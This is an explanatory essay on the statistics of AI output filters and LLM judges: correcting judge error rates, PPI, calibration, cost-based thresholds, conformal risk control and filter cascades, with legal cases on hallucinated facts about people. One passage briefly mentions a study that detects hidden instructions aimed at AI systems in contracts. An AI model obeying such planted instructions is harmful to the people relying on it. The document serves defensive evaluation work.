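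The sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. If people had labelled 100 bad and 100 good answers to measure the judge, the margin of error would be about 5.4 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 1% to 12%.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most answers are good and a small error in the false alarm rate affects many of them. For counting rare faults, labelling more good answers is therefore more useful than labelling more bad ones. Another 900 good answers would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points, while another 900 bad ones would barely change it. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten answers of each type first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

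### When the fault is rare

A judge's false positives distort the count more when the fault is rarer. Dobi and colleagues work through a case in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In 10,000 posts, the judge would catch 9 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag about 10 harmless posts. The measured rate would be 0.19%, almost twice the true one, because the false positives add far more to the count than the one missed violation removes.

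Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

But the correction needs a very precise estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless posts and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10. The true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected share of violations could be from about 0.01% to 0.16%.

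The problem is worse for the audit of 100,000 answers, where 0.5% of the passed answers were bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag about 5.4% of the passed answers. If the operator believed the specificity was 0.96, the formula would give an estimate of 1.8% bad answers, more than three times the true value. If the operator believed it was 0.94, the estimate would be negative.

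Alternatively, people can check every answer the judge flags. This removes the false positives, so the remaining count is a minimum that omits only the errors the judge missed. But with this judge, reviewers would have to read more than 5,000 answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the answers the judge reads, and the operator measures how far the judge's count is off. Suppose the judge flags 10% of all answers. In a sample of 1,000, it flags 100, while people find 67 bad ones. The judge's rate in the sample is 3.3 percentage points too high, so the estimate for all answers is 10% − 3.3% = 6.7%.

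A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

With *λ* = 0, the operator ignores the judge, and *λ* = 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the value that should make the estimate most precise.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled answers are a random sample of the same data. Its formulas give these margins for the example, assuming 1,000 human labels and a very large number of answers that only the judge has read.

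| Method | 95% margin around 6.7% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.9 points |
| PPI | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points |

In this case, an operator would do worse using the Rogan-Gladen formula than ignoring the judge. Plain PPI gains almost nothing. The judge helps somewhat with PPI++, which is about as precise as 1,600 human labels alone, but it can't replace human labelers.

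Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled answers are not a random sample. Suppose the operator measures the judge on an old test set in which half of the answers are bad. The judge flags 42.5% of that set, 7.5 points too low. PPI would add those 7.5 points to the 10% flagged in live traffic and give 17.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 6.7%, because it uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

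That advantage disappears if the error rates change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

The same quantity is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. When it is 0.09, the formula multiplies any error in the judge's flag rate by about 11. Fiedler found that PPI++ deteriorated more gradually as judges got worse. In one comparison of two models, using the judge's error rates on one model to correct the other's score gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

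### A production judge that reported no faults

Correction formulas don't help if the judge's findings are left out of the report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The researchers compared the gate's decisions with a thorough human review of the transcripts, including the assistant's actions in other software.

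In the first batch, people found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two of them, or 22%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, because there were so few cases. Zhang and colleagues put the gate's recall across batches at about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The scores also had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, didn't respond or broke one of a few fixed rules.

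The 0% therefore reflects how the company connected its software, not what a judge can detect. A single deliberately bad conversation would have revealed the problem. Connecting the judge's notes directly to the gate might not have worked well either. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the same testing program, and one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge had written notes on 57% of the larger set. If the two sets are comparable, most of the notes were false alarms.

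The errors that got through often involved more than one message. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after putting drinks in the cart and then asked to confirm the order. The assistant should check the cart before confirming, but a judge that looks only at the tone of the last reply would miss a failure to do so. A filter that checks one answer at a time would have similar trouble. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found across all batches did not fit any of the judge's categories.

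The Rogan-Gladen formula can't give a useful estimate when the gate flags nothing. Its numerator is then specificity minus one, so the estimate is zero or negative however many defects there are. If the gate had flagged 10% of conversations with a recall of about 20%, the formula would have put the true share of defective conversations between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact recall and the unmeasured specificity. Zhang and colleagues treat this range as an illustration, partly because they measured recall over recurring problems rather than individual conversations.

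The figures also don't describe ordinary customers, because a test program generated the conversations and favored difficult situations, such as large groups and complicated diets. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch relatively more errors in real traffic, where simpler ones make up a larger share.

Human reviewers miss errors too. The two people who labelled the 80 conversations agreed on eight of the defective ones. They disagreed on another eight, seven of which contained a real defect that one of them had overlooked. An audit by a single reviewer will therefore tend to undercount misses.

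Reviewers can also mistake good answers for bad ones. In the audit of 1,000 passed answers, a reviewer who wrongly rejected one good answer in 500 would count about two good answers as misses. If two of the five misses were errors of this kind, correcting them would lower the estimated false negative rate from 45% to 33%. It therefore makes sense for a second person to check every miss an audit finds, which here would mean rereading only five answers.

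## Where should the threshold be set, and who bears the errors?

A stricter threshold blocks more bad answers, but also more good ones. Even with accurate estimates of both error rates, an operator has to decide how many good answers it would give up to block one bad answer.

Those who favor blocking early argue that some errors can't be undone. A bank can't take back a customer's account number once a stranger has seen it, and a patient may swallow an invented dose before anyone corrects it. A customer who wrongly gets a stock message instead of an answer can usually ask again or phone the bank. *Removable Defects* (2026), a theoretical paper on when an automated system should act and when it should escalate a case, expresses this mathematically. As the harm from a miss grows, the best setting for the same detector allows more false alarms. The paper therefore calls a system "mis-built"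 if nobody can adjust its threshold to the stakes.

Others worry that a strict filter will lead people to stop using the assistant or switch the filter off. Bad answers are rare, so most people who encounter a filter see a false alarm. Suppose a strict filter catches 90% of bad answers, but half of a company's teams disable it. If all teams have similar traffic, it catches 45% of the company's bad answers. A milder filter that catches 60% would do better if every team kept it on.

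Chu and colleagues, who build filters at Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, measure a filter's usefulness by its false positive rate. They tested Qwen3Guard and found that its strict mode, which also blocks "controversial" prompts, tripled the false positive rate to 3.9%. Of the 21 harmless prompts it blocked, 18 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Someone who often writes about politics would therefore be wrongly blocked far more often than the overall rate suggests.

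### The cost rule

Both arguments are about costs, and a simple rule turns costs into a threshold. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being bad. A miss costs *M*, and a false alarm costs *F*. Delivering the answer costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) decides which computer-security alerts to raise by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. By the same rule, an operator that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Because only the ratio matters, a bank can set the threshold by deciding how many correct answers it would withhold to prevent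 one wrong fee, without estimating the harm in money.

The rule counts no loss when the filter blocks a bad answer, but the customer still leaves without an answer. The operator should subtract that loss from *M*.

The option to add a warning instead of blocking an answer changes the thresholds. Suppose blocking a good answer does 1 unit of harm, delivering a bad one does 9, and adding a needless warning does 0.2. If half of users heed warnings, a bad answer with a warning does 4.5 units of harm on average. The operator then causes the least expected harm by delivering answers with less than about a 4% chance of being bad, adding a warning between 4% and 15%, and blocking above 15%. Without the option of a warning, the operator would start blocking at 10%.

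### Why the score must be calibrated

The cost rule requires a real probability, but many filters give a score that only looks like one. One example is the verifier in the Leiden study on repairing answers, which gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared these scores with human annotations on 6,921 claims. The table groups the claims by score.

| Support score | Claims | Bad claims | Share bad |
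|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 46% |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 534 | 83 | 16% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 731 | 63 | 9% |
| 0.90 or higher | 3,606 | 108 | 3% |

The scores rank claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but they are not calibrated. If they were, more than 90% of the claims in the first row would be bad, but the true share is 46%.

Suppose an operator considers the two errors equally bad and treats each support score as the probability that the claim is supported. Under the cost rule, the operator should then flag every claim that scores below 0.50. This catches 1,035 bad claims but produces 1,549 false alarms, so it results in more errors overall than flagging nothing.

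To correct the scores, the operator can label a sample of claims and replace each score with the share of bad claims observed near it. If a miss does as much harm as nine false alarms, the operator should flag only the claims in the first two rows, where more than 10% are bad.

### The cost of each threshold

An operator with a labelled sample can also skip the probabilities and add up the weighted errors directly. The next table does this for the Leiden verifier. Each false alarm counts as 1, and the last four columns give the total when a miss counts as 1, 3, 9 or 20.

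| Flag claims scoring below | False alarms | Misses | Miss = 1 | Miss = 3 | Miss = 9 | Miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1,206 | 1,206 | 3,618 | 10,854 | 24,120 |
| 0.10 | 1,098 | 254 | 1,352 | 1,860 | 3,384 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 1,549 | 171 | 1,720 | 2,062 | 3,088 | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 2,217 | 108 | 2,325 | 2,541 | 3,189 | 4,377 |
| Flag everything | 5,715 | 0 | 5,715 | 5,715 | 5,715 | 5,715 |

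The best choice is different in every column. Flagging nothing is best until a miss is as bad as about 1.2 false alarms. Of all the thresholds Mulakkayala and colleagues list, including some between those in the table, 0.10 is then best until a miss is as bad as about five false alarms, and 0.90 is best once it is as bad as about eleven. Above about 32, the operator might as well flag everything.

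The study used a threshold of 0.50. Of the listed thresholds, this is the best choice only if leaving a bad claim in an answer is about 8 to 10 times as harmful as sending a sound claim for repair.

These break-even points depend on the share of claims that are bad. The claims here came from answers that a detector had already flagged, so 17% of them were bad. If the verifier had the same error rates on text where only 2% of claims were bad, a threshold of 0.10 would produce about 12 false alarms for each bad claim it caught. Using that threshold would then be better than flagging nothing only if a miss were more than about 12 times as harmful as a false alarm.

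### Maximizing F1 or capping false alarms

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, without discussing how much harm each kind of error does. For the Leiden verifier, that threshold is 0.10, with an F1 of 58.5%.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 implicitly sets the relative weight of wrongly flagged and missed items. F1 is twice the number of bad items caught, divided by the sum of the number of items flagged and the total number of bad items. Flagging one more item adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the item is bad. On average, this raises F1 only if the item's probability of being bad is more than half the current F1. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the highest achievable F1. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this result to detecting objects on the road.

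If 58.5% is the best achievable F1, the cut-off that achieves it is a probability of about 29%. By the cost rule, that cut-off is right when a miss is 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A better detector, with a best F1 of 90%, would have a cut-off of 45%, which treats a miss as only 1.2 times as bad. The ratio implied by maximizing F1 therefore depends on how good the detector is, not on whether the faults are wrong opening hours or wrong doses.

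An operator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms can cap their rate instead. *IdeaLens* (2026) does this for a detector of AI-generated ideas in writing, setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of 80,000 human-written documents exceed. An output filter could use the same method on good answers, which are easy to collect because most answers are good. Lower caps require larger samples. *IdeaLens* sets a threshold only if the expected number of false alarms in the sample is at least 25, so a cap of 0.25% requires at least 10,000 documents.

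A cap on false positives may fail on unfamiliar text, so *IdeaLens* measures the false positive rate again on every test set. The cap also doesn't limit misses, and with some detectors it leaves very little recall. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a harmful-content filter that reasons before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of the filter's scores were at 0 or 1. When many good answers share the same extreme score, a threshold must flag either all of them or none. With false positives capped at 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall. A filter trained to answer with just a label had much smoother scores, which the researchers could calibrate almost perfectly.

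### Conformal risk control

Operators who fear misses more can cap those. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For an output filter, the simplest version works like this:

1. People label answers until they have found *n* bad ones.
2. The operator chooses the largest acceptable share of misses, α.
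3. Software tries thresholds from the most lenient to the strictest. It stops at the first one where (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than α.

With 99 bad answers and a limit of 10%, the filter may miss at most nine. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next bad answer as a miss, as a precaution. The chance of missing that next answer is then at most 10% for any detector, even one with poorly calibrated scores.

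The probability is an average over all the samples that people might have labelled, so a threshold set from one sample can do somewhat worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed an average of 9.9% of the polyp area per image, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

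The lower the limit on misses, the more bad examples the operator needs. To promise no more than 1% misses, the operator needs at least 99 bad answers, even if the filter catches every one. *Removable Defects* notes that a well-run system stops producing labelled disasters, so the examples have to come from past failures, simulations or other people's systems.

The guarantee assumes that labelled and future answers are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Future bad answers must therefore resemble the labelled ones, and a new model, topic or group of users can break this assumption. It also requires an error measure that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. The share of bad answers missed meets this condition, but the share of delivered answers that are bad may not, because a stricter filter sometimes removes mostly good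 answers.

The method can also produce many false alarms. If the detector's scores were random, the software would meet a 10% limit on misses by flagging about 90% of all outputs.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much output a filter must withhold to keep the error rate of the delivered output below a limit. If an assistant's error rate is *μ* and the limit is α, the filter must withhold at least (*μ* − α) / (1 − α) of the output. A 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in a standard test collection, so with a limit of 10%, even a perfect filter would have to withhold 15.6% of the model's output. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%, the minimum was 35.6%.

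Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error in delivered output exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests, and adjusting the threshold during use didn't reduce that number. A different method met the limit in all 16, but it required knowing whether each withheld output was correct, so an operator would need someone to check each one.

Filters that remove individual claims have a similar problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filters meant to guarantee that every remaining claim is true in a target share of answers, such as 90%. An empty answer counts as true, and the filters left many answers empty when the target was strict. When the researchers set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to a small open model's answers, the filters could fall short of the target, most clearly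 in math.

The researchers then replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled sample restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) adds that the answers left after such filtering are often incomplete or unhelpful, and that using a language model to make them read smoothly can bring fabrications back.

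### Several filters at once

An assistant may have one filter for each of the four faults, and a clean answer has to pass them all. If each filter has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, together they wrongly stop 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of clean answers. The total would be lower if the filters often flagged the same clean answers, but it can't exceed 4%. A team that tests only its own filter will measure 1% and miss the higher combined rate that users experience.

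Each filter could have a false positive rate of about 0.25% to keep the total at 1%, but an equal split is rarely best. The operator can apply the cost rule to each fault separately, which gives a stricter threshold for leaked passwords than for clumsy repetition.

Using two filters for the same fault can reduce both computation and false alarms. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes the usual design, known as a cascade, for software that searches documents. A model that uses little computation scores everything. A score below a lower threshold or above an upper one decides the case, and the doubtful cases in between go to a second model that uses more computation.

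A simpler version sends the expensive model only what the cheap one has flagged. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested this on contracts with hidden instructions for AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every document, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked its flags. The second check removed all the false alarms without reducing recall, and the process cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything.

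That result won't hold for every pair of models. Take the earlier filter, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, on 10,000 answers of which 200 are bad. It flags 650 answers, and only these go to a judge. Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the filter's. The number of wrongly blocked answers falls from 490 to about 25, but the number of missed bad answers rises from 40 to 56. Rechecking flagged answers cannot recover the 40 bad ones that the first filter passed. To catch some of those, the operator also has to send the judge borderline answers that the filter passed.

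*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade for checking users' prompts. The first stage decides whenever it is at least 70% confident in either verdict, and a larger model handles the remaining prompts. The first stage settled 123 of 130 prompts, and the full cascade made one error and no false alarms. The cascade took 42 milliseconds on average, while the larger model alone took only 22 on its specialized chip, so the cascade mainly reduced the load on that chip.

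Using the same confidence limit for both verdicts makes sense for Chen's system, which puts an extra penalty on false alarms. It would be dangerous where misses do more harm than false alarms. A prompt with a 25% chance of being harmful would pass, because the low-compute stage is 75% confident that it is safe. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any prompt with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

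### Thresholds in deployed systems

AWS and OpenAI both suggest a starting threshold of 0.7 for their checks on unsupported claims, but a high score is good in Bedrock and bad in OpenAI's Guardrails library. OpenAI advises raising its threshold to between 0.8 and 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, or lowering it toward 0.6 to catch subtler errors.

The table shows what these and two other default thresholds would imply under the cost rule if the scores were calibrated probabilities.

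| Filter | Acts when | Chance of a fault at the threshold | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock grounding check | Grounding score is below 0.7 | 30% | 2.3 false alarms |
| LettuceDetect | Token score is above 0.5 | 50% | 1 false alarm |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Confidence is 0.7 or higher | 70% | 0.43 false alarms |
| HaluGate | Token score is 0.8 or higher | 80% | 0.25 false alarms |

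Neither AWS nor OpenAI presents its score as a calibrated probability, and LettuceDetect and HaluGate judge tokens, not whole answers, so the ratios implied by their default thresholds don't show how harmful the developers think a miss is. The ratios are still a reason to test a default before using it. Taken literally, OpenAI's default implies that a false alarm is more than twice as harmful as a miss, which would be odd for medical advice, though perhaps sensible for a shopping assistant.

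The right threshold depends on how common bad statements are. In OpenAI's benchmark, half of the 300 statements are bad. Raising the default judge's recall from 80% to 95% catches about 22 more of them and adds only about nine false alarms, which almost any operator would accept. If only 2% of 10,000 statements were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the same change would catch 30 more bad statements and add about 600 false alarms. That would be worthwhile only if a miss did more harm than 20 false alarms.

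### Who bears each error

The operator chooses the threshold, but the errors often harm someone else.

| Fault | A miss mainly harms | A false alarm mainly harms |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claim | The user who relies on it | The user who loses a sound answer |
| Invented fact about a person | The person named | Users who ask about that person or a namesake |
| Personal data | The person it identifies | The user who needs a contact detail or their own record |
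| Repetition loop | The operator, who pays for the tokens | The user whose list or code stops early |

An operator that counts only its own costs will choose a different threshold from one that counts everyone's. Suppose a false alarm costs a bank 1 unit and a leaked account number costs it 4 in complaints and staff time. By the cost rule, the bank should block above a 20% chance of a leak. If the leak also costs the exposed customer 95, the total is 99 and the threshold falls to 1%. That customer may never have used the assistant and has no say in the setting. Fines and damages can narrow the gap by making the operator pay for some of the harm.

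The privacy organization noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI that test how far European data-protection law applies to invented facts. Both rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate.

The first, from 2024, concerned a man whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it could not. It could block data on prompts such as the man's name, but only by filtering all information about him. Such a filter would block every wrong birth date, but also every true answer about him. Few people would consider that worthwhile just to prevent a wrong birth date.

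The second complaint is much more serious. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes how a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and received an invented story that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, mixed with details that resembled his real life. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), the man said he was most scared that someone could read the text "and believe it is true". noyb asked Norway's data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained online search and become more accurate.

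The two cases call for very different thresholds, although both involve an invented fact about a named person. An operator could require strong evidence before letting through a claim that someone committed a crime, but tolerate more doubt about minor details. The stricter threshold would block some true reports of convictions, but that does much less harm than calling an innocent person a murderer.

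Confirmed breaches of the GDPR can cost a company up to 4% of its global annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It is still uncertain whether the law covers invented statements about people. In October 2026, Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the Norwegian complaint. Jansen also questioned whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data. If some don't, the accuracy rule won't apply to them, and the person named may have to rely on other laws, such as those against defamation.

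Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026), describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it had made a mistake. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault because the company had warned users and had safeguards against invented facts. The student had also shown no actual harm.

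Under that approach, a company with reasonable safeguards may not have to pay for errors that get past them, so users bear more of those errors. Air Canada, by contrast, was held responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. Cai concludes that courts are increasingly holding providers responsible for managing the risk of invented facts. That would give operators a financial reason to choose stricter thresholds.
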